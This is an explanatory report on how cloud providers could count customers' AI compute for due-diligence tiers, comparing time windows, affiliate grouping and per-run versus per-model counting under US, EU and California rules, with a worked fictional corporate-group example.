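# Counting compute for cloud due diligence tiers: time windows and affiliated companies

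## What a compute tier counts, and for whom

A compute tier is a group of cloud customers who use similar amounts of computing power and whom the provider must therefore check equally thoroughly. Cloud providers rent out computers in data centers, and developers of large artificial intelligence (AI) models are among their heaviest users. Under a tiered rule, a small customer might give little more than a name and a payment card, while one above a higher threshold would also have to show who owns it, who runs it and what it plans to use the computers for. Banks already work this way under a practice called know-your-customer (KYC), identifying every client and looking harder at the risky ones.

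To apply a tier, a provider needs one number for each customer. The counting rule turns usage records into that number. It must specify what kind of computing to add up, over what period (the window), and which companies count as one customer. Few laws have needed to specify these things so far, because few count compute by customer.

### Why compute, and what became of the idea

Microsoft called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on users of advanced AI computing in 2023. Later that year, Egan and Heim (2023) developed the idea into a scheme for the US government in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They observe that the models most likely to show dangerous new abilities need the most computing power to train, and that developers mostly rent that power. Because the provider bills by the hour, it already has the records to measure usage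 without looking at the customer's code or data. It can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a chip can't be recalled once it has left the country.

That last point mattered because of a gap in export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had held since 2009 that the controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals and preferred to watch the largest users.

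They admit that compute is a rough proxy. Some specialized models that raise worries about chemical and biological weapons need little compute to train, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability, so the government would have to revisit the threshold regularly. They suggest starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million.

Egan and Heim also expected nearly every customer's usage to be either far below the threshold or well past it. If that were right, the details of a counting rule would hardly matter, since no plausible reading of it would move anyone across the line. The assumption is weaker than it looks, because the same paper has training requirements doubling every six to twelve months, which would take a customer from a quarter of the threshold to the threshold in one to two years. The assumption also leaves out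 inference, the running of a finished model to answer users' requests. A company that mostly serves users accumulates operations every day, and its total for the year could fall anywhere, including close to the threshold.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives providers a wider role: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and, in some cases, enforcing rules against them. It uses the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much compute a customer has consumed, and notes that a customer's total is an upper bound on any single workload within it. A provider that sees a total of 6×10^25 operations therefore knows, without inspecting the workloads, that the customer did not complete a 10^26-operation training run on its machines, though the customer may have run part of a larger job elsewhere.

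The US proposal closest to these ideas began as a measure against hacking. An executive order of January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify their foreign customers. The department first asked for comments in September 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order of October 2023, added a duty to report foreigners who train very large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) put both requirements into a proposed rule on January 29, 2024. Providers would have had to run an identification program for foreign customers and report certain transactions that could lead to the training of large models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024).

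The identification program applied to every foreign customer, however small, and the reporting duty depended on the training of a particular model. Neither duty was a tier, and nobody would have had to add up a customer's compute over a year. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, listed the rule as not enacted in an entry based on a copy from March 2025, and no final version is known to have followed.

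As of late 2026, the customer check remains mainly as a condition of selling chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, allows case-by-case approval of some chip exports to China and Macau if, among other conditions, the recipient screens its remote users with "rigorous" KYC procedures. The exporter must also list intended cloud users in eight places, including China, Macau and Russia, and users elsewhere whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) is headquartered in one of those eight. A tier like the one Egan and Heim had in mind, which would also cover domestic customers, is still only a proposal in the United States.

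### Operations, speed and chip-hours

An operation is a single calculation, typically one multiplication or addition of two numbers. It is usually abbreviated as FLOP, for floating-point operation, after the format in which computers store most of the numbers in AI work. The number of operations measures work done, while operations per second, or FLOP/s, measure speed. People use "compute" for both, and a rule that does the same is likely to cause confusion, because the total number of operations keeps growing for as long as the machines run and the speed does not.

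Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster, above which the cluster's owner had to report its existence. A cluster with a peak speed of exactly 10^20 operations per second would need about 34 days to perform 10^26 operations if it ran at 34 percent of that peak.

Cloud bills show neither quantity. They show chip-hours, one chip-hour being the rental of one chip for one hour. The conversion is

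$$\text{operations} = \text{chips} \times \text{hours} \times 3600 \times \text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilization}$$

where utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Heim and colleagues give an example: about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization, get to 10^26 operations. That is 129.6 million chip-hours, or roughly 7.7×10^17 operations for each.

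The result in this example also depends heavily on the assumptions. Its figures imply a peak of about 6.3×10^14 operations per second per chip. With an assumed peak of 10^15, the same bill converts to 1.6×10^26 operations. With the original peak and full utilization, it converts to 2.9×10^26. So a threshold in operations means little unless the rule fixes the conversion or requires measurement. Heim and colleagues describe both methods, a "theoretical" estimate based on rental records and an "empirical" one based on hardware readings such as chip counters, power draw or network traffic.

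A total in operations also doesn't show how fast the computing was done. About 14,800 of the same chips would reach 10^26 too, but they would need a full year, four times as long as the 60,000. This is why Heim and colleagues want providers to track speed as well. Suppose a developer trains a model for 45 days with one provider and then for 45 more with another. Each provider sees only 5×10^25 operations, half the reporting threshold, but each would easily notice 60,000 chips running on one customer's account.

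Export controls measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits used for each number). A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000. If it performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second, its TPP is still 16,000. The multiplication is meant to stop makers from changing the score by quoting speed at a lower precision. TPP doesn't depend on how long chips run, so a rack that sits idle all year has the same total as an identical one that runs constantly.

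### The counting rule as a sum

With the unit settled, one sum can express a counting rule for accumulated operations:

$$C=\sum_{i\in F}\;\sum_{p\in P}\;\sum_{w\in W}\;\sum_{t\in T}x_{i,p,w,t}$$

Here *x* is the number of operations that company *i* ran on the machines of provider *p*, for workload *w*, on day *t*. *F* is the set of companies that the rule treats as one customer, *P* the providers whose records go into the count, *W* the workloads in scope and *T* the days in the window. If *C* exceeds the threshold, the customer is in the tier.

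Each of the four sets is a legal choice, and a drafter can settle any one of them without touching the others.

*F* might include only the company that signed the contract, or it might also include affiliates, which are other companies tied to it by ownership or control. Laws define those ties differently; US sanctions, for example, apply the test of 50 percent ownership or more. Egan and Heim would have providers identify a customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, and detect a single entity posing as several customers. They do not say whether two genuine companies with the same owner should have their usage added together. A rule could also count only part of an affiliate's usage toward the customer's total, and each *x* would then need a weight between zero and one.

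*P* may be a single provider, which then works from its own records, or every provider the customer uses, in which case somebody has to pool the figures. Egan and Heim favor providers exchanging information but warn that US antitrust law may restrict it.

For *W*, the narrowest choice is one training run, a single continuous job that adjusts a model's parameters. The widest is all the compute the customer is billed for. Egan and Heim estimate that development as a whole could take two to four times the compute of the training, because developers experiment and start again. On that estimate, a developer whose final run took 3×10^25 operations would have used between 6×10^25 and 1.2×10^26 in total. A threshold of 10^26 would not cover this developer if it counted only the final run, but could if it counted all of development.

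The time window, *T*, is the easiest to forget. Egan and Heim refer to accumulated operations but never say when the count resets. Read literally, their count never does, so a customer that uses a steady 10^25 operations a year would reach a 10^26 threshold after ten years without having done anything new. With a twelve-month window, the same customer would never reach the threshold.

The choices are legally separate, but their effects on the total depend on each other. For example, adding a subsidiary to *F* does not change a provider's count if *P* includes only that provider and the subsidiary rents all its machines from a competitor.

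### Sorting customers and licensing supply

A compute tier sorts customers for due diligence. When a customer crosses the threshold, the provider asks more questions and keeps better records, but the customer can normally go on computing. A ban or license requirement restricts the supply itself, making a transaction that crosses the threshold unlawful unless the government permits it. US export controls work this way. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, requires a license to supply chips to data centers that rent out significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

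The same compute count can trigger both customer checks and limits on sales. Egan and Heim wanted checks for every customer above their threshold, plus a license requirement before a provider could sell that much compute to anyone on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organizations under special export restrictions. The checks can also limit sales in practice, because Egan and Heim would have providers cut off a customer that reached the threshold before its checks were finished.

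Wrongly treating two companies as one customer causes paperwork and some delay under a due diligence tier, but it stops a lawful sale under a license rule. A drafter can therefore combine companies' compute more readily in a tier.

Timing differs as well. The government has to decide on a license before the goods move, when nobody yet knows how many operations the buyer will run, so a measure of capacity suits licensing better. The January 2026 chip rule, for instance, uses a TPP limit of 21,000, and anyone can work out from a chip's specifications whether it falls below that. A tier can instead use a running count of the customer's operations. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, so that checks can begin before the customer reaches it. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, the warnings would come at 5×10^25 and 8×10^25.

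### The Alder case

A fictional corporate group lets us try different counting rules on the same facts. The tier in the example starts above 10^26 operations in twelve months. Alder Holdings, the parent company, rents no computing power itself, but four companies with ties to it do.

| Company | Tie to Alder Holdings | Operations | Workload | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Labs | Alder owns 100 percent | 4×10^25 | One training run | P |
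| Birch | Alder owns 60 percent | 3×10^25 | 2×10^25 inference, 1×10^25 other work | P |
| Cedar | Alder owns 50 percent, Dogwood Corp the other 50 | 4×10^25 | No inference | Q |
| Elm | Alder owns no shares but controls it by contract | 2×10^25 | No inference | Q |
| All four | | 1.3×10^26 | | |

The usage runs from July 1 to June 30, and each company does half of its computing before January 1. At the rate in the H100 example above, the Alder Labs run alone would occupy 24,000 chips for 90 days.

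## Counting by training run or by model

Alder Labs used 4×10^25 operations on a single training run. A rule that counts by training run would compare only that figure from the Alder table with the threshold. A rule that counts by model is somewhat wider, because it adds up all the stages of work on one model, however many jobs they took. Both windows open when the developer starts the work and close when it ends, rather than on fixed dates, so the window for a model that keeps getting updates may never close. Most AI laws with a compute threshold use one of these two windows.

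### One run at a time

Executive Order 14110 left the Commerce Department to decide which models were large enough for cloud providers to report. Until it did, a model qualified if its training required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster in a single data center with fast internal links and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

The cluster condition could have excluded large training runs from reporting. In Heim and colleagues' example, 60,000 H100 chips reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. Their figures imply a peak speed of 3.8×10^19 operations per second for the whole cluster, well short of what the condition requires. A foreign customer could have run the cluster for a few days longer and passed 10^26, and the provider would have had nothing to report. But an H100 can also perform roughly 2×10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same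 cluster a peak of 1.2×10^20, enough to meet the condition. The order did not say which number format to use. Splitting the chips evenly between two data centers would have kept each site below the required speed in either format.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the January 2024 proposal would require a provider to report once it had "knowledge" of a past or future transaction that could allow a foreign person to train a large model. The legal news site Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* quotes the trigger as a transaction that "results or could result in the training" of such a model, and adds that a later change in the arrangements could also trigger a report. The provider would have to identify the customer and describe the training run. JD Supra's *Deadline to Comment on Proposed Rules* explains "training run" here as the process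 by which a model learns from data using computing power, which could cover one job or a series of them.

Foreign resellers of US providers' capacity would also have had to report, through those providers, so a customer could not have avoided the rule simply by renting from one.

"Could result" is a broad phrase that covers even a run that may never start. The proposal also defined a large model without giving a number. Mondaq quotes the definition as covering any model with "the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model", or with other "technical parameters of concern". The department planned to publish the conditions separately, as a binding interpretation that it could update. The law firm Wilson Sonsini criticized the definition's general language in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*. The criticism seems fair, because a provider can't compare a customer's usage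 with a threshold that hasn't been set.

None of this took effect. Revoking the 2023 order removed the stated legal basis for the large-model duty, but not for the identification of foreign customers, which rests on the January 2021 order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's companion proposal of September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, covered reporting on model development and computing clusters. It was still a proposal when the 2023 order was revoked.

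No single run in the Alder group would trigger a per-run rule set at 10^26 operations, although the four companies together used 1.3×10^26. The Alder Labs run reached 40 percent of the threshold. Cedar used 4×10^25 operations in total, so even if it did only one run, that run would have been the same size as the Alder Labs run. Elm could have used at most 2×10^25 in one run, and Birch at most 1×10^25, excluding inference.

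### Adding the stages together

Developers now build a large model in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers and completed tasks. The developer may also use an existing model to write some of the training data, which is called synthetic data. Cumulative training compute is the total compute used in whichever of these stages a rule includes.

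Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, and its provider then has extra safety duties. According to the Act's preamble, this total includes compute used for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also count these stages. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

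California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The list does not mention synthetic data.

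New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Both laws take effect at the start of 2027. They regulate developers, as California's law does, and do not require cloud providers to calculate a compute total for their customers.

Suppose a developer spends 8×10^25 operations on pretraining, 1×10^25 on synthetic data and 2×10^25 on reinforcement learning.

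| What the rule counts | Total | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest single stage | 8×10^25 | More than 10^26 | Below |
| The stages SB 53 names | 1.0×10^26 | More than 10^26 | Exactly at the threshold, so not above it |
| All three stages | 1.1×10^26 | More than 10^26 | Above |
| All three stages, EU threshold | 1.1×10^26 | More than 10^25 | Above, eleven times over |

No single stage exceeds 10^26 operations, but the three together do. On a literal reading, SB 53 doesn't cover the model, because pretraining and reinforcement learning total exactly 10^26 and the law applies only above that. California could argue that producing the synthetic data was part of the original training run, and the text doesn't settle the point. An exact tie matters little in practice, because nobody measures compute that finely. But whether the 10^25 operations used to produce synthetic data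 count would decide the outcome for any developer whose other stages total between 9×10^25 and 10^26.

Synthetic data raises another problem because generating it is a form of inference. A rule that counts training compute but excludes inference must specify whether it counts the compute used to generate this data.

SB 53 also addresses a timing problem with any running total. The developer in the example would cross 10^26 operations only near the end of training, after many safety decisions have been made. The law therefore covers a person who has started training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power to qualify, so a developer planning to use 1.2×10^26 operations is covered from the first day. This test works for developers because they know their own plans, but a cloud provider would have to ask for them.

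A model's compute count can keep growing after release. If a developer releases a model trained with 9×10^25 operations and adds 4×10^24 operations of training every three months, the third update brings the total to 1.02×10^26. The model becomes a frontier model nine months after release, even though the third update is no larger than the first two.

### Restarts, mergers and descendants

Long training runs stop often, usually because some of the thousands of chips fail. The developer saves copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals and resumes from the latest one. If every restart counted as a new run, hardly any large model would exceed a per-run threshold, and a developer could avoid the rule by deliberately stopping at 9×10^25 operations and resuming in a new job. A per-run rule therefore has to treat jobs that continue from the same checkpoint as one run, which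 makes it close to counting by model.

Compute is harder to count when a developer goes back to an older checkpoint. Suppose a run reaches 6×10^25 operations and starts to go wrong. The developer returns to the checkpoint at 4×10^25 and needs 5×10^25 more to finish. The final parameters result from 9×10^25 operations, but the developer has used 1.1×10^26. A rule could reasonably use either figure. The lower one is a better guide to what the finished model can do, while the provider bills for the higher one.

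The gap is wider when a developer abandons a run. A developer that gives up on one model after 7×10^25 operations and builds another from scratch with 6×10^25 has used 1.3×10^26, yet neither model exceeds 10^26. Egan and Heim's estimate for development as a whole suggests that this kind of compute use is normal, and counting by model leaves most of it out. SB 53 could still cover the developer if it had planned to use more than 10^26 operations on the first model, though the law does not specify whether abandoning the plan ends coverage.

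Developers can also merge models, for instance by averaging the parameters of two versions, which takes almost no computing. If both versions come from one base model that took 6×10^25 operations, and each had 1×10^25 operations of further training, adding their totals gives 1.4×10^26 but counts the base model twice. Counting each operation once gives 8×10^25, which is below the threshold. This seems the better method, since the base model was trained only once, but it requires knowing that the two versions share a base.

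Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose training the teacher took 3×10^26 operations, generating the examples took 5×10^24, and training the student took 2×10^25. The student's total is 2×10^25 if the rule counts only its own training, 2.5×10^25 with the synthetic data, and 3.25×10^26 with the teacher's training as well. The narrowest count may badly understate what the student can do. A company that bought the teacher's answers through a paid service can't calculate the widest count, because it has no way of knowing how much compute the teacher's training took. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, avoided this calculation by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

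When a developer makes several versions of a base model, the compute counted for each depends on whether it starts from the base or from the previous version. For example, a developer might train a base model with 9×10^25 operations and then make ten specialized versions, each with 5×10^24 operations of extra training. The developer uses 1.4×10^26 operations in total in both cases. If all ten versions start from the base, each totals 9.5×10^25 and none crosses the 10^26 threshold. If each version builds on the one before, the third and all later versions cross it.

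The opposite problem arises when the base model is already over the threshold, because everyone who modifies it might inherit the full count. California's earlier bill, SB 1047 of 2024, had a separate test for this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would itself be covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations. The EU's test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

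SB 53 reaches a similar result, though less obviously. Suppose a small company applies 10^22 operations of fine-tuning to another firm's model that took 2×10^26. The fine-tuned model is arguably a frontier model, because the original run counts. But the law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the frontier model threshold, and the small company has not. So training done by another firm counts toward the model's total but not the developer's. A drafter of a due diligence tier could borrow the rule for developers, since the tier applies to customers.

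### What the provider can see

A developer can resolve all of these cases much more easily than a provider can. The developer knows which checkpoint each job started from, where the data came from and which attempts failed. A provider sees chips, hours and perhaps network traffic. It can probably tell that thousands of closely linked chips have run one job for a month, but not whether that job continued last month's model or started a new one. If the developer did the pretraining elsewhere, the provider has no record of it.

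In the Alder case, provider P can see the 4×10^25 operations of the Alder Labs run and Birch's 1×10^25 operations of work other than inference. If Birch was fine-tuning the Alder Labs model, the model's total is 5×10^25, but P could learn that only by asking. If Cedar and Elm had also put all of their computing into that model on provider Q's machines, the total would be 1.1×10^26. A rule that counts by model would then cover the model, but neither provider would have enough records to know that.

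Two American proposals show ways around this. The 2024 Commerce proposal relied on what the provider knew, which keeps the duty manageable but gives the provider little reason to find out more. The April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have required anyone operating a computing cluster to have written procedures for customers who used enough computing resources to train a covered model, including a procedure for assessing whether a prospective customer meant to deploy one. The trigger was the amount of compute, so the operator would not have had to work out what the customer had trained. That makes the bill closer to a due diligence tier than anything in the 2023 order.

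Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed the narrower SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 applies its compute test to developers and their models and places no matching duty on cluster operators.

Better records could make a count by model possible. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every workload with its type, user, chip type, chip-hours, model and data. One of their example entries shows 96,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, spent on research and development for a model called m5. An auditor could add up the hours in all such entries for m5 and convert them into operations. Dean and Larsen want the logs for a different purpose, to show how much of a company's compute goes into making AI more capable. They warn that their basic method is not robust enough to verify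 a slowdown in AI development, because companies would be under pressure to cheat, but they think additional measures could keep the error at around 6 percent. Cloud customers would be under the same pressure if crossing a due diligence threshold were a heavy burden, though extra paperwork is a weaker reason to falsify records than a limit on research.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will apply, how complicated the calculation is, and whether people outside the company can verify it. Counting by model makes it fairly easy for a developer to tell in advance whether the law will apply, but hard for outsiders to verify the calculation.

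### Frontier models below 10^26

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so for years the case for 10^26 rested largely on outside estimates. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations in training, and some had used considerably less.

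backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. So adding up the stages, which took the earlier example over the threshold, would not take these models over it. A wider definition still might, if Anthropic's figure leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data or train teacher models.

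"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. In an earlier post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, he guessed 1.3×10^27 for Mythos 5, and nothing Anthropic disclosed rules that out. He had put the mid-sized Opus 4 series at about 3×10^26, but now thinks that versions 4.5 to 4.8 probably fell below 10^26.

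Nesov suspects that part of his error came from assuming 8-bit training when Anthropic may have used 16-bit. The same chips typically perform about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in an hour, so a cloud provider that estimates a customer's total from chip-hours, without knowing the number format, can be wrong by a factor of two.

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains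 more efficiently than they do. Companies rarely ask for rules that they expect to affect them more than most of their competitors, which makes the disclosure more credible, but nobody can test the efficiency claim unless competitors publish their own figures.

A threshold of 10^25 would easily cover the Alder Labs model, but it would also cover many old models. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2×10^25 operations, and GPT-4 is weak by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4 and a Claude model at 9×10^25 both fall between 10^25 and 10^26, so neither threshold separates them.

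The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, had predicted this drift in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It wrote that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, so a fixed threshold will miss strong new models while still catching inefficient older ones. At that rate, developers would need about 53 months to match a 10^26 model with 10^25 operations, and an annual review could keep up. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 alone tripled what a given amount of compute achieves. If that happened every year, the same tenfold reduction would take about 25 months, and a legislature that needs a year to pass an amendment would be acting on a figure already well out of date.

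According to backslashN, the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 operations, a developer with the tripled efficiency would still need 10^26 to match it. On his numbers, a compute threshold still has some use, as long as it falls as methods improve.

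Anthropic's executives have also discussed measuring capability more directly. McCandlish wants rules to account for what a model can do and how far AI is speeding up research. Kaplan's post examines pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies set limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so progress at that stage would not show up in it. A compute rule that counted only the pretraining run would have the same gap. Loss is also of little use to a cloud provider, which would need the customer's model to measure it.

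The finding is less of a problem for a tier that counts by customer. A developer that trains two models in a year, each with 6×10^25 operations, stays below 10^26 under any rule that counts by run or by model. But its provider has supplied 1.2×10^26 operations, and can read that total from its own records once the rule sets the start of the year.

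## Counting over a calendar year or a rolling period

A customer's yearly total depends on how the rule defines a year. A calendar-year total resets to zero on January 1. A rolling total covers the latest twelve months, and the provider recalculates it every day as old usage drops out and new usage comes in. A less common method keeps all past usage in the total but counts older usage for less. All three methods use the same daily records, but they can put the same customer in different tiers.

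### The formulas and the daily routine

Each day the provider converts the chip-hours a customer used into operations and stores the result as $u_t$ for day $t$. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's September 2024 proposal for AI developers, a combined multiplication and addition counted as two operations. A provider that counted it as one would record half as much.

For a fixed period that began on day $b$, the total is

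$$A_t=\sum_{s=b}^{t}u_s$$

The provider's system adds each day's usage to a running total, compares the total with the threshold, and resets the total to zero when the next period starts.

For a rolling period of $n$ days, the total is

$$R_t=\sum_{s=t-n+1}^{t}u_s=R_{t-1}+u_t-u_{t-n}$$

With $n=365$, the system adds today's usage to the running total, subtracts the usage from 365 days ago and compares the result with the threshold. The provider has to keep a year of daily figures and apply any correction to the day the usage occurred. If a customer gets a refund in May for chips that failed in February, the provider has to change the February figures.

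A decaying total follows

$$D_t=\lambda D_{t-1}+u_t,\qquad \lambda=2^{-1/h}$$

where $h$ is the half-life, the number of days after which an operation counts for half. The system multiplies yesterday's total by $\lambda$, adds today's usage and compares. With a half-life of 253 days, a steady customer's total levels off at about one year's usage, which makes the method comparable with a twelve-month window. Its drawback is that customers may find it hard to follow. Usage never drops out on a known date, and an operation from three years ago still counts for 5 percent.

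### The gap at the turn of the year

Suppose a tier covers customers that use more than $L$ operations in a calendar year. A customer can use $L$ at the end of one year and $L$ at the start of the next without exceeding $L$ in either year, so it stays out of the tier despite using $2L$ operations in well under twelve months. This is the most it can use in any twelve consecutive months without entering the tier, because those months overlap at most two calendar years and it can use at most $L$ in each. If the tier also covered customers that use exactly $L$, the customer would have to stay just below $2L$.

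A rolling total removes the gap. The total $R_t$ is the usage in the twelve months ending on day $t$, so if usage in any twelve-month period exceeds $L$, the provider knows on the day that period ends.

The gap is large enough for a real training run. A customer that ran the 60,000 H100s from the earlier example continuously from October 3 to March 31 would perform 2×10^26 operations in total but only 10^26 in each calendar year, so it would never enter a tier that starts above 10^26.

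A calendar-year count would also miss the Alder group, because half of its usage falls on each side of January 1. If its four companies used nothing outside July to June, each calendar year's total is 6.5×10^25. The rolling total reaches 1.3×10^26 on June 30. If usage was even within each half, the rolling total passed 10^26 on April 8. A fixed year from July to June would also have caught the group, but only because those dates happen to match Alder's usage. This assumes the rule treats the four companies as one customer and pools the records of providers P and Q. Neither provider alone supplied more than 7×10^25.

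| Usage | Highest calendar-year total | Highest rolling total, 12 months | Highest decaying total, 253-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder group, July to June | 6.5×10^25 | 1.3×10^26 | 8.2×10^25 |
| 60,000 H100s, October 3 to March 31 | 1.0×10^26 | 2.0×10^26 | 1.6×10^26 |
| A steady 9×10^25 a year for many years | 9×10^25 | 9×10^25 | 9×10^25 |

The decaying total catches the 180-day run but misses Alder, because some of the group's early usage has faded by June. It can also miss a customer that uses nearly $2L$ in a year, by using $L$ in one burst and then adding about $L/365$ every day, just enough to replace what fades. Over 180 days the most that customer could use is about $1.5L$, which is still better than the $2L$ possible under a calendar-year count.

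A rolling count works only if somebody checks it every day. Suppose a provider calculates the twelve-month total on the last day of each quarter, and a customer uses 10^26 operations in March and another 10^26 the following January. The December 31 total includes only the March usage. The next March 31 total starts from April 1, so it includes only the January usage. The customer has used 2×10^26 operations in eleven months, but the total was never above 10^26 at any check. Quarterly reports are fine if they give the highest daily value of $R_t$ in the quarter.

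A drafter who prefers fixed dates could narrow the gap by setting a limit of $L/4$ for each quarter. Any twelve-month period overlaps at most five quarters, so a customer outside the tier could use no more than $1.25L$ in that period. But a customer that did all its year's work in one quarter would enter the tier at a fourth of the annual threshold.

Providers' billing records should make a daily rolling count manageable.

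### The Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used the calendar year to limit how much advanced AI chip capacity each recipient could get without a license. The rule required a license to export these chips anywhere in the world, but BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) made an exception for small orders that "do not present significant national security risks". The exception's text, BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), capped it at 26,900,000 TPP per recipient per calendar year. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so the yearly allowance was about 1,700 chips.

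The cap applied to shipments from all exporters together. It also applied to the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Exporters could not see what their competitors had shipped, so BIS required the recipient to certify, before an exporter used the exception, that it had not already received its full allowance that year. The recipient also had to notify BIS when it had received the full amount. According to *New BIS License Type C75*, the export filing system also got a separate code for these shipments. The code would have let officials compare the certificates with actual deliveries.

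A buyer could have received 1,700 chips on December 31 and 1,700 more on January 1. BIS could ignore this because even a double allowance was far too small for frontier training. At the rate in the H100 example, 3,400 chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. Doubling matters more for a due diligence tier whose threshold is close to the amount of compute that causes concern.

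Chips also last from one year to the next, so a buyer that took its full allowance three years running would own about 5,100 of them, although each year's count began at zero. The cap slowed the growth of a buyer's stock but didn't limit its eventual size. This part of the design has no obvious equivalent in a compute tier, because a count of operations measures use directly and operations don't last as chips do.

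BIS chose a rolling period elsewhere in the same rule. Exporters notifying it of certain chip sales to China and other restricted destinations would have had to list the buyer's approvals from the past 12 months. A pending sale has a date to count back from, and officials reviewing a sale in January would want to know about an approval in December.

The allowance was never tested in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded that this announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally rescind the regulations until November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the bureau removed "a number of license exceptions"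 and kept the one for chip manufacturing. The small-order exception was presumably among those removed, since the worldwide license requirement it eased was also removed.

### How long the window should be

A window shorter than a training run covers only part of it. A run of 1.2×10^26 operations over 180 days, which would occupy about 36,000 H100s at the earlier rate, exceeds a threshold of 10^26 when counted in full, but a shorter window might not include enough of the run to reach it.

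| Rolling window | Highest total during the run | H100s that reach the threshold by running constantly |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2×10^25 | 180,000 |
| 90 days | 6×10^25 | 60,000 |
| 12 months | 1.2×10^26 | 14,800 |
| 3 years | 1.2×10^26 | 4,900 |

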